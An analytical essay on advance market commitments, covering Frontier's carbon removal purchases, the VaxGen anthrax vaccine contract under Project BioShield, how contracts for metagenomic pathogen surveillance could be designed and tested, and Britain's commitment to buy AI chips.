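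The contract also sets milestones that Charm has to pass before it delivers anything. Under the standard version of the contract, according to Latitude Media's *What to know about Frontier's carbon removal offtake template* (2024), a supplier can get six extra months to settle issues such as permits and energy supply. A supplier that delivers too little earns less. If it falls below a minimum share of the year's volume, the buyers can cancel, but they can't claim damages for the shortfall. The supplier doesn't have to post collateral or buy replacement tons elsewhere. The buyers can leave only on a few grounds, such as a serious breach of contract.

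These terms are generous to suppliers because Frontier expects some technologies to fail, and heavy penalties would discourage people from trying them. But a supplier that can miss its target without a penalty has little reason to promise a cautious amount, so the tons under contract are a poor forecast of how many will be delivered.

### Measuring a product the buyer cannot see

Carbon removal is harder to measure than vaccine deliveries, for which UNICEF could count doses. Measurement is easiest in closed systems such as direct air capture, in which machines extract carbon dioxide from the air. It is much harder for enhanced weathering, in which a company spreads crushed rock on fields and the rock absorbs carbon dioxide as it breaks down. The company has to take field samples and use models to estimate how much carbon the rock has removed and how much has leaked back.

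Klitzke, Hausfather and Ransohoff (2022), in *Quantifying delivered carbon removal as a buyer of early technologies*, set out Frontier's approach. They rate methods from 1 to 5 according to how confidently scientists can measure the removal. A method at level 1 is better suited to a research grant, while one at level 3 or above can receive large purchases. The supplier then estimates each source of uncertainty, and the buyer counts fewer tons:

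delivered tons = net tons × (1 − uncertainty discount)

In a hypothetical example, an enhanced weathering company offers 100 tons of carbon removal at $250 each. The buyer discounts the tonnage by 34%, to 66 tons, which raises the price to $379 per counted ton. A direct air capture company offers 100 tons at $800 each, and discounting its tonnage by 5% raises the price to $842. Weathering is still much cheaper, even though its removal is harder to measure.

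The discount also gives companies a reason to improve their measurement. If the weathering company has a contract at $379 per delivered ton and cuts its discount from 34% to 20%, it is paid for 80 of every 100 tons instead of 66, which raises its revenue from the same rock by about a fifth. It should be willing to spend up to that extra revenue on sampling and research.

Klitzke and colleagues call the confidence ratings "inescapably subjective". They accept uncertain methods because they would rather remove 10,000 tons with 60% confidence than 1,000 tons with 90%. This is reasonable if errors are independent, since overestimates at some sites will offset underestimates at others. But if scientists have misunderstood how a type of rock behaves in soil, the estimates for every project that uses it will be wrong in the same direction, and buying from more suppliers won't offset the error.

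Frontier tries to prevent disputes about measurement. Its standard contract specifies what counts as delivery, and for enhanced weathering Frontier worked with scientists from Yale and Georgia Tech on a rubric for sampling and modelling. Independent registries, which did not exist for these methods in 2022, now verify the tons. Buyers pay only for verified removal, so the supplier waits for its money if a verifier has doubts. Buyers may be able to claim damages if a supplier has delivered invalid tons, which is one of the few situations in which the standard contract allows them.

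The vaccine donors left such judgements to an independent committee, but as of 2024 Frontier's staff still analysed each supplier's first delivery. Because Frontier acts for the buyers, this gave it a say in whether its clients had to pay. Suppliers therefore have as much reason as buyers to want strong outside registries.

### Deliveries and prices in late 2026

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted to spend $679 million on 1,835,427 tons, an average of $370 a ton, according to *Progress*, Frontier's public dashboard. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of the contracted amount, more than two thirds of it since November 2025.

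Many of the tons aren't due yet, and some plants will not start until 2028 or later, so the 5% is not a success rate. But for all the remaining tons to arrive by the end of 2030, suppliers will have to deliver more than 400,000 a year, about six times the recent pace. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) reported that in 2025 its suppliers began building plants able to remove 1.4 million tons a year. That would be more than enough if the plants worked and Frontier's members got most of the output, but other buyers will take some of it.

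Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste underground, shows how tight the schedules can be. It delivered all 1,666 tons of a prepurchase, and in May 2024 Frontier announced a $58.3 million agreement with it for 152,480 tons by 2027. Vaulted delivered 12,000 tons in 2024, which Frontier called the most of any carbon removal company. In 2025, all of Frontier's suppliers together delivered about 23,000 tons. Even if Vaulted had delivered all of that, it would have had more than 117,000 tons left to deliver in two years.

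The announced deals show a wide range of prices:

| Supplier | Method | Signed | Payment | Tons | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charm Industrial | Oil from plant waste, injected underground | May 2023 | $53 million | 112,000 | $473 |
| Heirloom | Direct air capture | November 2023 | $26.6 million | 26,900 | $989 |
| Lithos Carbon | Enhanced weathering | December 2023 | $57.1 million | 154,240 | $370 |
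| Vaulted Deep | Organic waste, injected underground | May 2024 | $58.3 million | 152,480 | $382 |
| Terradot | Enhanced weathering | December 2024 | $27 million | 90,000 | $300 |
| Phlair | Direct air capture | February 2025 | $30.6 million | 47,000 | $651 |
| Hafslund Celsio | Carbon capture at a waste incinerator | April 2025 | $31.6 million | 100,000 | $316 |
| 44.01 | Mineralisation in underground rock | October 2026 | $11.7 million | 20,932 | $559 |

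Price seems to depend more on the removal method than on the date of the deal. Prices for direct air capture and enhanced weathering were lower in later deals, but those deals were with different companies, so the lower prices aren't evidence that any one company's costs fell. Heirloom, however, reported cutting its price by more than half between 2021 and 2023.

Frontier has also become less certain about its $100 target. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) puts the eventual cost of direct air capture at $200 to $300 a ton, well above the limit in Frontier's criteria. The estimate is $80 to $120 a ton for one of Frontier's favourite newer methods, which leaves ground-up alkaline rock in piles to absorb carbon dioxide. Five months earlier, the letter to buyers had put the cost of that method below $80.

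The same letter admitted that many suppliers had delivered late or fallen short of their contracts in 2025, without naming them. The causes included slow verification, equipment that performed worse as companies scaled it up, and long waits for underground storage to open. Elsewhere in the market, Running Tide, an ocean carbon removal company, shut down in 2024. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) raises the concern that its closure discouraged investors from backing other ocean projects.

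### Dependence on Microsoft

Frontier has bought much less carbon removal than Microsoft, which is not a member. S&P Global put Microsoft's purchases at 36.4 million tons and Frontier's at about 1.8 million. As of April 2026, Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all disclosed purchases of long-lasting removal, according to *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026).

In 2026, news outlets reported that Microsoft had paused its purchases of carbon removal, but it didn't stop entirely. In June it agreed to buy nearly 37,000 tons from the Indian company Alt Carbon (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). Alt Carbon had received a Frontier prepurchase two years earlier. In August, Loupia (2026, *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %*), citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft's purchases were down 80% from a year earlier, while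 its spending on AI infrastructure had reached $41 billion in a single quarter.

Rink finds some comfort in the rest of the market. Buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier accounted for 17% of the tons under contract but 90% of those delivered, partly because Microsoft and Frontier sign long contracts for plants that don't exist yet. Much of the removal delivered to the other buyers came from biochar, a form of charcoal that made up 80% of all deliveries in 2025.

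Frontier's head of deployment, Hannah Bebbington, told Latitude Media that new buyers and government rules have arrived more slowly than Frontier hoped. In June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million from companies including Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce and the AI developer Anthropic. It plans to make 10 to 15 larger commitments, with contracts running as late as 2040, and will favour places where governments are likely to take over the cost.

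Frontier now reports a total commitment of $1.8 billion. By 2023, new members had raised the first fund to about $1.03 billion, so the total should be above $1.9 billion. The difference suggests that at least $90 million of the earlier pledges is no longer committed. Meta, one of the five founders, is no longer listed among the buyers on Frontier's website, but its absence may not explain the gap.

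Microsoft buys 20 times as much carbon removal as Frontier, so Frontier can't take credit for the growth of the whole market. There is better evidence that it made a difference to very young companies. By the end of 2024 it had been the first customer of 26 of the 33 companies in its prepurchase programme. In an anonymous survey of its latest group, 71% of founders said Frontier's launch had played a role in their decision to start a company. Those founders had just received money from Frontier, and the survey left out applicants Frontier had turned down, so the true effect is probably smaller.

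### Experts instead of a fixed specification

While Frontier was designing its contracts, one of the economists advising it asked, "Is this even an AMC?" The organisers decided it was close enough. They acknowledged that Frontier buys expensive carbon removal from companies whose removal may become cheap, whereas a standard AMC would buy only the finished product, removal at under $100 a ton.

By the usual definition, Frontier isn't an AMC, because meeting its criteria doesn't entitle a company to be paid. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies, and by June 2026 its members had bought from 53, according to Trellis. Frontier is open to many methods but picks which companies to buy from, so a description quoted by Devex, that it "doesn't pick a horse", is true only of methods. It is better described as a joint purchasing fund that signs offtake agreements and makes some grant-like payments.

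This discretion makes the promise weaker for a company that Frontier hasn't chosen. The developer in the earlier example needed $200 million above its production costs to justify $40 million of research with a 20% chance of success. If Frontier's experts chose only half of the successful developers, the developer's chance of being paid would drop to 10%, and it would need $400 million. Prepurchases reduce the problem, because a company can find out what Frontier thinks of its method before spending most of the money.

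Hold-up can also return for a company that develops a working method before it has a contract. Other customers would protect the company, but there are fewer of them when Microsoft cuts back its purchases.

Frontier gains the freedom to pay companies different prices. If it had offered everyone $400 a ton, Heirloom, whose price was $989, would have stayed out, and Terradot would have received $9 million more than it agreed to accept. Companies with cheap methods might have used up the whole fund, leaving nothing for methods that are expensive now but could later become cheaper or operate at a larger scale. Frontier can also look for gaps in the field. After noticing that only a handful of teams were working on piles of ground rock, it invited researchers to test the method on mine waste in Quebec.

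Expert selection seems right for carbon removal, because the buyers care about what a method may become in 20 years, which no test can establish today. But it depends heavily on the judgement of a small team. In 2024 Frontier had about 16 employees, who spent most of their time vetting suppliers. If a sponsor can test the finished product, as with a vaccine, an open offer gives developers a firmer promise and needs fewer people to run it.

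### Advice for starting another commitment

The founder's guide in Works in Progress gives three conditions for using an AMC. First, developers are holding back because they doubt anyone will pay. Second, the sponsor can describe the product at least partly but does not know who can best make it. Third, the product will still need support after it is invented, until ordinary buyers take over. If the sponsor already knows the right supplier, a direct contract is simpler, and if the invention will spread through the market without further support, a prize may be enough. Carbon removal meets the third condition only in part, because ordinary buyers may never appear.

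The guide recommends interviewing dozens of possible suppliers about what is stopping them, and finding one large buyer early to attract others. Frontier's organisers tested their plans on about ten potential buyers and five suppliers, and launched after seven months. The author thinks capable teams are scarcer than money.

RMI, an American clean-energy non-profit, advises sponsors to define the product by what it must achieve and to review the definition regularly, so that they don't lock in a poor technology. It also advises them to decide in advance who checks suppliers and who has the final say. RMI warns that payment on delivery works only for fairly mature products, which helps explain why Frontier needed prepurchases as well.

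A reader of Stan's forum post summarizing the guide, *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, mentioned a group that was considering an AMC for "AI safety credits". Such a scheme would need a unit to pay for. Frontier can spread its money across rock dust, air filters and buried waste because it buys the same unit from each, a ton of carbon dioxide removed, even if the tons are hard to measure. AI safety has no equivalent unit, so a sponsor would probably have to write a separate specification for each product it wanted.

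## Biodefence purchases, from stockpiled vaccines to early warning

Governments buy vaccines and drugs against biological weapons hoping never to use them. Almost nobody else wants them, so the developer of an anthrax vaccine depends on one or two customers. In 2004 the US Congress tried to solve this problem with Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund that let officials promise to buy a product up to eight years before they expected it to be licensed.

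The Project BioShield Act followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. According to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the government agreed a quantity and a price in advance, and paid only after the product had met the requirements and reached the national stockpile. If the company missed its deadline, the government could end the contract without paying. The advance agreement removed the risk that nobody would buy a successful product, but the company still bore the whole risk that development would fail.

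### The VaxGen contract

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but it required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted a vaccine that worked in three doses or fewer. In 2002 and 2003 it gave development contracts to VaxGen, a small American biotechnology company, and Avecia, a British one. These contracts reimbursed the companies' costs, so they were push funding.

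In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed BioShield's first and largest purchase contract. VaxGen would receive $877.5 million for 75 million doses, or $11.70 a dose, and had to deliver the first 25 million within two years. At the time, VaxGen was still testing whether the vaccine stayed stable in storage and was at least a year from finishing its mid-stage trials. Industry experts told GAO that even a large drug company could not realistically have met the schedule.

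Estimates of VaxGen's chances varied widely. The table multiplies each estimate by the contract price to give the average payment VaxGen could expect, before subtracting the cost of making the doses.

| Source of estimate | Chance of success | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A government official | 80–90% | $702–790 million |
| Industry experts, for a vaccine at that stage | 30% | $263 million |
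| A VaxGen official | 10–15% | $88–132 million |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates the full cost of developing a vaccine at $500 million to $1.2 billion. NIH had paid for some of the work, but VaxGen had to finance any further development itself and then manufacture 75 million doses. VaxGen itself estimated that the contract was probably not worth the risk if the government enforced it as written. Its officials told GAO that they had counted on the government being flexible about the deadline. The government extended the deadline by two years in May 2006.

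Pull funding is supposed to spare the sponsor from judging a developer's chances, but HHS still had to judge VaxGen's because its offtake agreement named VaxGen as the supplier. If HHS had offered the same price to any company whose vaccine met the specification, a wrong guess about VaxGen would have mattered less, and Avecia would have had a reason to hurry.

The purchase also disrupted the research it depended on. After HHS signed the purchase contract, NIH cancelled several later milestones in VaxGen's development contract to free up money for earlier ones the company was struggling to meet. VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left during the trials.

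Meanwhile, the requirements changed. The contract called for a vaccine that doctors could give in an emergency under a "contingency use" procedure, a phrase the FDA did not use. Seven months after the signing, the FDA published draft guidance on what it would need before allowing emergency use of an unlicensed product. NIH had assumed that a BioShield product would be about 30% of the way to a licence, but it thought the guidance described one that was 85% to 90% of the way. VaxGen now faced tests it had not planned for, but the price was fixed.

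The agencies also hadn't agreed on how they would use the vaccine. The intended use mattered because the FDA wants much more safety data for a vaccine that millions of healthy people might take than it may accept for a treatment given to a few dying patients. It didn't learn how the other agencies planned to use the vaccine until late 2005. HHS had begun buying BioThrax as a stopgap, and in January 2006 the FDA said that the new vaccine would be used only after the stock of BioThrax had run out.

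In November 2006 the FDA blocked VaxGen's next trial because the company's data did not show that the vaccine was stable enough. HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December, after VaxGen missed the deadline for starting the trial (CIDRAP, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006). The government lost two years but kept the purchase money, because VaxGen had delivered no vaccine. GAO found that other biotechnology companies now doubted whether the government could define what it wanted to buy.

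### Later purchases

On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law allowing HHS to pay up to half of a BioShield contract at milestones before delivery. Under those terms, VaxGen could have received as much as $439 million before delivering a dose. The law also led to a new agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds late-stage development directly. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* noted that BioShield had attracted small companies instead of the large drug makers it was meant to attract, and that the government was moving towards paying for research.

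This mixture of push and pull funding produced results, though slowly. In 2007 HHS ordered 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, under a contract with milestone payments. The FDA licensed the vaccine in 2019, and it became the main vaccine used in the United States during the 2022 mpox outbreak. By then most of the doses the government had bought years earlier had expired. In 2023, almost 19 years after the VaxGen contract, the FDA approved a two-dose anthrax vaccine from Emergent, the maker of BioThrax. BARDA had funded the new vaccine's development and started buying it before approval.

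Stockpiled doses expire, so maintaining a stockpile means paying repeatedly to replace them. GAO calculated that BioThrax worth $123 million would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009. The armed forces were vaccinating soldiers with the same product from a separate stock, so GAO recommended a shared stockpile, with the military using the oldest doses first. Most countermeasures have no comparable regular user to take doses before they expire.

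A newer BioShield contract covers cefiderocol, an antibiotic for drug-resistant infections that the Japanese company Shionogi already sells to hospitals. According to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*, the contract, signed in April 2026, is worth up to $482 million. It includes plans for an American factory and for studies of the drug against plague and melioidosis, two diseases that an attacker could spread deliberately. In August BARDA placed a first order of $36.9 million, about 8% of the maximum. Further orders are optional for BARDA, so a company deciding how large a factory to build can't count on the full $482 million.

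### Advance purchases of Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government backed six Covid-19 vaccines at once. Experts gave a vaccine at VaxGen's stage a 30% chance of success. If each of the six had had only that chance, and their outcomes had been independent, the chance of all six failing would have been about 12%, compared with 70% for a single vaccine.

Pfizer's contract was the closest to the original BioShield model, because the government paid nothing unless regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer was big enough to finance its own trials. Moderna was much smaller, and BARDA gave it nearly $1 billion for development before the government ordered doses. The government also promised up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine from Sanofi and GSK that American regulators never authorised.

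The acceptance test was clearer than VaxGen's. In June 2020, weeks before Pfizer signed, the FDA announced that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. In October it added a requirement for two months of safety data on a typical participant, but the companies could meet it by waiting a little longer. Covid-19 was also so common that large trials could show within months whether a vaccine worked. Anthrax is too rare for such trials and researchers can't expose volunteers to it, so the FDA has to rely on animal studies.

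Pfizer could also expect to sell its vaccine worldwide, and would probably have developed one without the American order. The order's main benefit to the United States may have been an early place in the queue. No other buyers are queuing for an anthrax vaccine, so the government's promise matters more to the developer, and breaking it does more damage.

### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

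Vaccines and drugs are of little use until someone notices the outbreak. Most surveillance relies on tests such as PCR, which look for the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance. These tests are cheap and sensitive but can miss a virus nobody expected. Metagenomic sequencing breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and records each fragment's sequence, called a read. Software then matches the reads to known organisms and sets aside those it can't identify.

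In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, a proposal published by IFP, Grimm describes three jobs for AI in this analysis. A model trained on months of ordinary samples would pick out a few hundred strange reads from billions. A second model would predict the shape of the protein each one encodes. An AI agent would then investigate further and dismiss most of the reads as harmless. If one protein resembled the one that influenza viruses use to enter human cells, the agent would alert a person, even though the sequence matched no known virus. The design is plausible, but Grimm gives no measurements of how often it would find a new virus or raise a false alarm.

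The forum essay *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* distinguishes between methods that look for suspicious features in a sequence and methods that look for a sequence becoming more common over time. The second kind could detect a new virus that resembles nothing in the databases, but it needs steady samples from a large population, because a change in who uses the sewer can look like a change in disease.

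Few buyers pay for this kind of monitoring. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects swabs from international travellers and wastewater from aircraft and cities, but Grimm found that the agency's funding was largely restricted to tests for known pathogens. Philanthropy has filled some of the gap. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now called SecureBio Detection, listed the foundation Open Philanthropy as its main funder. During the 2026 football World Cup, the wastewater-testing company Biobot ran a metagenomic programme with academic laboratories. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) described the programme as an experiment.

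The Department of Homeland Security could become another buyer. Its officials said in September 2026 that new technology was forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

### The cost of finding a rare virus

Let *a* be the share of all reads that come from the pathogen, and *k* the number of pathogen reads that the software needs to recognise it. The laboratory then has to produce

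*N* = *k* / *a*

reads in total. If the pathogen makes up one in ten million reads and the software needs 100, *N* is one billion. In a comment on the forum post *Predicting virus relative abundance in wastewater*, a reader reported paying $13,000 for ten billion reads, so a billion would cost about $1,300.

Real values of *a* vary so much that one in ten million is only a rough guide. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people had been infected. When 1% of the population caught Covid-19 in a week, the virus made up about 240 of every billion reads in one study and 0.4 in another. Finding 100 reads would therefore take about 420 million reads in the first study and 260 billion in the second.

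They also estimated what it would cost to monitor one site for a year, with a threshold of 100 reads. The costs depend on which study's data they used, and on how many people have been infected by the time the system detects the virus:

| Virus | Share infected at detection | Southern California data | Northern California data | Ohio data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
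| Norovirus | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| Covid-19 virus | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| Covid-19 virus | 0.01% | $7.87 million | $1.98 million | Over $1 billion |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it infects the gut and reaches the sewer in large amounts. The differences between places probably come from both the sewers and the laboratories' methods.

Detecting a virus at 0.01% instead of 1% means finding it when it has infected a hundredth as many people, which gives about 20 days' extra warning if infections double every three days. Based on the Northern California data, this earlier detection would cost an extra $1.8 million a year at each site. That looks cheap compared with a pandemic, but a national network would need many sites.

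Laboratories can cut the cost by using molecular bait to pull out the viruses they care about. For the Covid-19 virus at 0.01%, this reduced the estimated cost from $7.87 million to $287,000 with the Southern California data. But the bait has to match viruses chosen beforehand, so it may make a new virus harder to find.

Sequencing aircraft wastewater saves money without that drawback. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, compared waste from Boston's airport with sewage from the city. Human viruses were typically 13 times as abundant in the aircraft waste, mainly because it contained fewer of the bacteria that live in sewers. When one person in 1,000 has Covid-19, the sequencing needed to find the virus would cost about $1,000 for city sewage and $75 for aircraft waste. The analysis covered four days of samples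 from one airport.

An aircraft sample also contains waste from fewer people, and more sequencing can't find a virus that isn't in the sample. If 0.04% of travellers are infected, a sample from 1,000 of them has a 33% chance of including an infected person, and a sample from 5,000 has an 86% chance.

### What a detection contract could pay for

The simplest contract would pay for samples processed or reads produced, which are easy to count but are poor measures of protection. With the Ohio data, a laboratory needed about 600 times as many reads to find the Covid-19 virus as with the Northern California data. A contract that paid by the read would reward a supplier for sequencing bacteria in sewage and give it no reason to improve its methods.

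A contract could also pay for speed. Grimm proposes that laboratories turn swabs into data in under 24 hours and wastewater in under 48, and publish the data within another day. A buyer can check this from timestamps, although a supplier can meet the deadlines and still miss the virus. Prompt reporting is worth paying for because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week but only 1.6-fold in two days.

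A buyer cares most about detection, but a reward for finding a new pathogen before it infects, say, 0.04% of travellers would not work because such events are too rare. Suppose the chance of one is 5% each year and a detection network costs $80 million a year to run. Over a five-year contract, the chance of any event is about 23%, so even a supplier that never missed one would need a reward of about $1.8 billion to break even, on average, on its $400 million of costs. The supplier would also have to borrow the $400 million. If no event occurred in those five years, the buyer would not know whether the network worked.

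The buyer could test detection by secretly adding synthetic genetic fragments to aircraft waste before the supplier takes its sample. The fragments would be unable to infect anyone and would match no catalogued virus. The buyer could raise the dose each day to imitate a growing outbreak, and the supplier would earn its bonus if it raised the alarm before the dose reached an agreed level. If the supplier passed 20 such tests in a row, the buyer could be fairly confident that it detects more than 86% of signals of that kind, because a supplier with a lower rate would pass all 20 less than 5% of the time.

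These tests would need several safeguards:

- The buyer would have to keep the sequences secret and change them often. Otherwise the supplier could make bait for the test signal and earn the bonus with a system that would miss a real virus.
- The contract would have to deduct money for false alarms. A network that checks six airports every day analyses about 2,200 samples a year, and a 1% error rate would produce 22 false alarms. BioWatch, the air-sampling network that Homeland Security has run since 2003, raised more than 100 alarms in its first decade or so, none of them caused by an attack.
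- Someone independent would need a sealed record of each test, so that health officials could quickly find out whether an alarm was real. This matters even more if the data are public, because outsiders may spot the signal too.

The contract should also define the target as a concentration of genetic material rather than a share of people infected. Nobody knows how much of a new virus each patient would shed, and Grimm and colleagues' estimates for the Covid-19 virus differed several hundredfold between studies. Planted signals can show that a supplier finds a given amount of unfamiliar RNA, but not how many people would be ill by the time a real virus reached that level.

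### Paying by subscription

A vaccine dose remains useful for years after the government buys it, but a surveillance network protects people only while it is running. A subscription therefore suits a surveillance network, because the government pays a fixed fee to keep the service available regardless of how much it uses the service.

Since 2022 the National Health Service in England has paid fixed annual fees of up to £10 million each for two antibiotics, regardless of how many packs hospitals use. BARDA, by contrast, buys one of them, cefiderocol, by the order. Doctors try to keep new antibiotics in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company that relied on sales alone would earn little from them. A disease-detection network has the same problem to a greater degree, because it can go a decade without finding anything alarming.

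A subscription that paid the full fee regardless of quality would be close to push funding. The buyer could make part of the fee depend on results. For example, a subscription of $80 million a year could include $60 million for processing samples on time and up to $20 million based on how well the supplier detected planted signals. The supplier could then cover wages and rent in a bad year but would still earn less if it missed signals.

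Subscriptions also need a buyer that keeps paying. CDC started its National Wastewater Surveillance System in 2020, and by May 2026 its money was due to run out unless Congress added more, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). A company that had built laboratories for such a network would be exposed to hold-up because it would have few other customers for them. A multi-year contract would protect the company but could leave the government paying an outdated price. The reader who paid $1,300 per billion reads was correcting an earlier figure of $8,000. The contract could lower the fee as the market price of sequencing falls.

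### The proposals of August 2026

In August 2026, IFP recommended that CDC spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. It argued that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in biology, because attackers mainly lack knowledge while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment. The $80 million matches the budget in Grimm's earlier proposal:

| Programme | Annual cost | Aim |
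|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | Detect a respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers are infected |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04% of travellers are infected |
| Patients' samples that tested negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Detect diseases that make people ill quickly |

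Grimm based the detection targets on simulations, so they have not yet been shown to be achievable in practice, though a contract could test them. The wastewater programme would cost about $1.7 million per airport, which seems reasonable compared with the estimates for city sewage.

CDC's budget request for 2027 included Biothreat Radar, a programme with metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. The House Appropriations Committee supported funding the request in full and approved the bill that contains it by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and NACCHO, which represents local health departments, could not tell whether a $15 million increase in the bill's vaccination budget was for vaccination or for Biothreat Radar.

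Biothreat Radar would be push funding unless CDC tied payments to suppliers' performance. Pull funding may fit the analysis software better than sample collection. IFP wants the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, to keep funding AI tools that scan the data. Once CDC publishes enough data, the unit could hide artificial outbreaks in part of it and pay whoever finds them earliest with the fewest false alarms. Small teams could enter the contest without building a laboratory.

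IFP also wants BARDA to make advance purchase commitments for broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses. IFP gave no price, quantity or specification. A specification would be hard to write because the drug is meant for a virus that may not exist yet. BARDA could require the drug to work in the laboratory and in animals against several families of virus, including some that the developer wasn't told about in advance. These undisclosed tests would resemble the planted signals in wastewater and would stop a company from tailoring its drug to the test.

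To avoid repeating the VaxGen dispute, BARDA would have to agree with the FDA, before signing a contract, on who would take the drug and what safety data the drug would need. A drug for patients in intensive care can have side effects that would be unacceptable in a pill for healthy people who have been near an infected person. BARDA would also have to decide who pays to replace the stock when it expires.

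BARDA's budget is another obstacle. The agency received $1.8 billion for 2026, about half of the $3.5 billion in the Center for Global Development's design for an antiviral commitment. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported an official estimate that BARDA would need $13.7 billion in 2027 to prepare properly for emergencies. Unless Congress provides much more, BARDA would have to spread a $3.5 billion antiviral commitment over many years or take money from its other vaccines and drugs.

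## Britain's advance commitment to buy AI chips

Unlike anthrax vaccines, AI chips have an enormous commercial market. But a few suppliers dominate it, and a start-up with an unfamiliar design may struggle to find its first customer. In November 2025 the British government promised to be that customer, and a year later it awarded contracts to three companies.

### From £100 million to three contracts

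The UK government first announced the commitment in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, which offered up to £100 million to start-ups that build good AI hardware but "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment". The science secretary, Kendall (2025), told Parliament that the government would buy their products for public supercomputers "once they reach a high performance benchmark", subject to due diligence. Her department modelled the promise on the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. Kendall conceded that £100 million "sounds small" compared with American and Chinese spending.

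In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million. The money is part of a £750 million budget for a new supercomputer in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. Another £250 million will pay for more specialised chips later. The remaining £350 million covers the data centre, related infrastructure and hardware from established suppliers.

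The department planned to award the contracts that summer, but the awards came on 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) named Fractile, OLIX and Lumai as the winners of contracts worth £146.8 million, £3.2 million below the budget. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) found no official explanation for the difference.

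The purchase fits the usual definition of an AMC poorly, although the government calls it one. In effect, Britain held a competition and then signed something close to offtake agreements. Before December, the government had promised "up to" a certain sum, subject to due diligence, so a developer couldn't count on the money. It now has contracts, but only with three named companies. A fourth company that builds a better chip next year can't collect any of the £146.8 million and will have to compete for the later £250 million.

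### What the chips must do

The chips are for inference, which means running a trained AI model. Most data centres do this on graphics processors (GPUs), which use a lot of power and produce a lot of heat. Lumai's processors calculate with light instead of electrons. OLIX is developing a range of chips that each specialise in one part of a model's work, according to Telecompaper's *AI chip start-up Olix wins equity investment from Sovereign AI fund*. Fractile designs chips together with the software and systems around them.

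Officials wrote in notes to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* that the commitment would buy hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware", but they did not explain how anyone would test this. A chip might answer each user faster than a GPU but cost more per answer, or use less electricity but run only certain kinds of model. A company that knows which model the test will use can tune its chip to that model, and the chip may do badly on models researchers want to run two years later.

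The date of the comparison matters too. Suppose a start-up's chip does twice as much work per pound as the best rival on sale in December 2026, and rivals improve by 50% a year. By early 2028, about 14 months later, the best rival will do 1.6 times as much work per pound, and the start-up's lead will have shrunk from 100% to about 25%. Suppliers would prefer a fixed benchmark because they can design for it. A benchmark that moves with the market protects the government from buying outdated chips, but a supplier could then deliver everything it planned and still miss the benchmark.

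The announcements and the plan leave out most of the terms that a supplier would care about:

| Term | What the government has announced |
|---|---|
| Total price | £146.8 million |
| Each company's share | Not announced |
| Performance required | Better than current state-of-the-art hardware; measure, test and comparison date not announced |
| Who judges the result | Not announced |
| Delivery | Computer's first phase due in early 2028; no timetable for each company |
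| Payment | Originally promised once products reached the benchmark; contract schedule not announced |
| Penalty for missing the target | Not announced |
| Security of the chips | No requirement announced |

The procurement notice *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* is for a separate purchase of cloud services. British law normally requires departments to publish contracts of this size, with confidential parts removed, so more of the terms may become public in 2027.

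Kendall's original promise was pull funding, because a company had to reach the benchmark before the government bought anything. The contracts may be less strict, because a chip designer usually pays a manufacturer long before it has anything to deliver, and a start-up may have asked for money in advance. If the government paid 30% on signing, for example, about £44 million of the total would be push funding.

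A supplier that misses the target could receive more time or lose its contract, both of which happened to VaxGen. The government could also accept slower chips at a lower price. A failure would do less damage here than in the anthrax case, because the computer will combine several kinds of chip and can run without one of them. Ordering from three companies with different designs also reduces the risk that none of the chips work.

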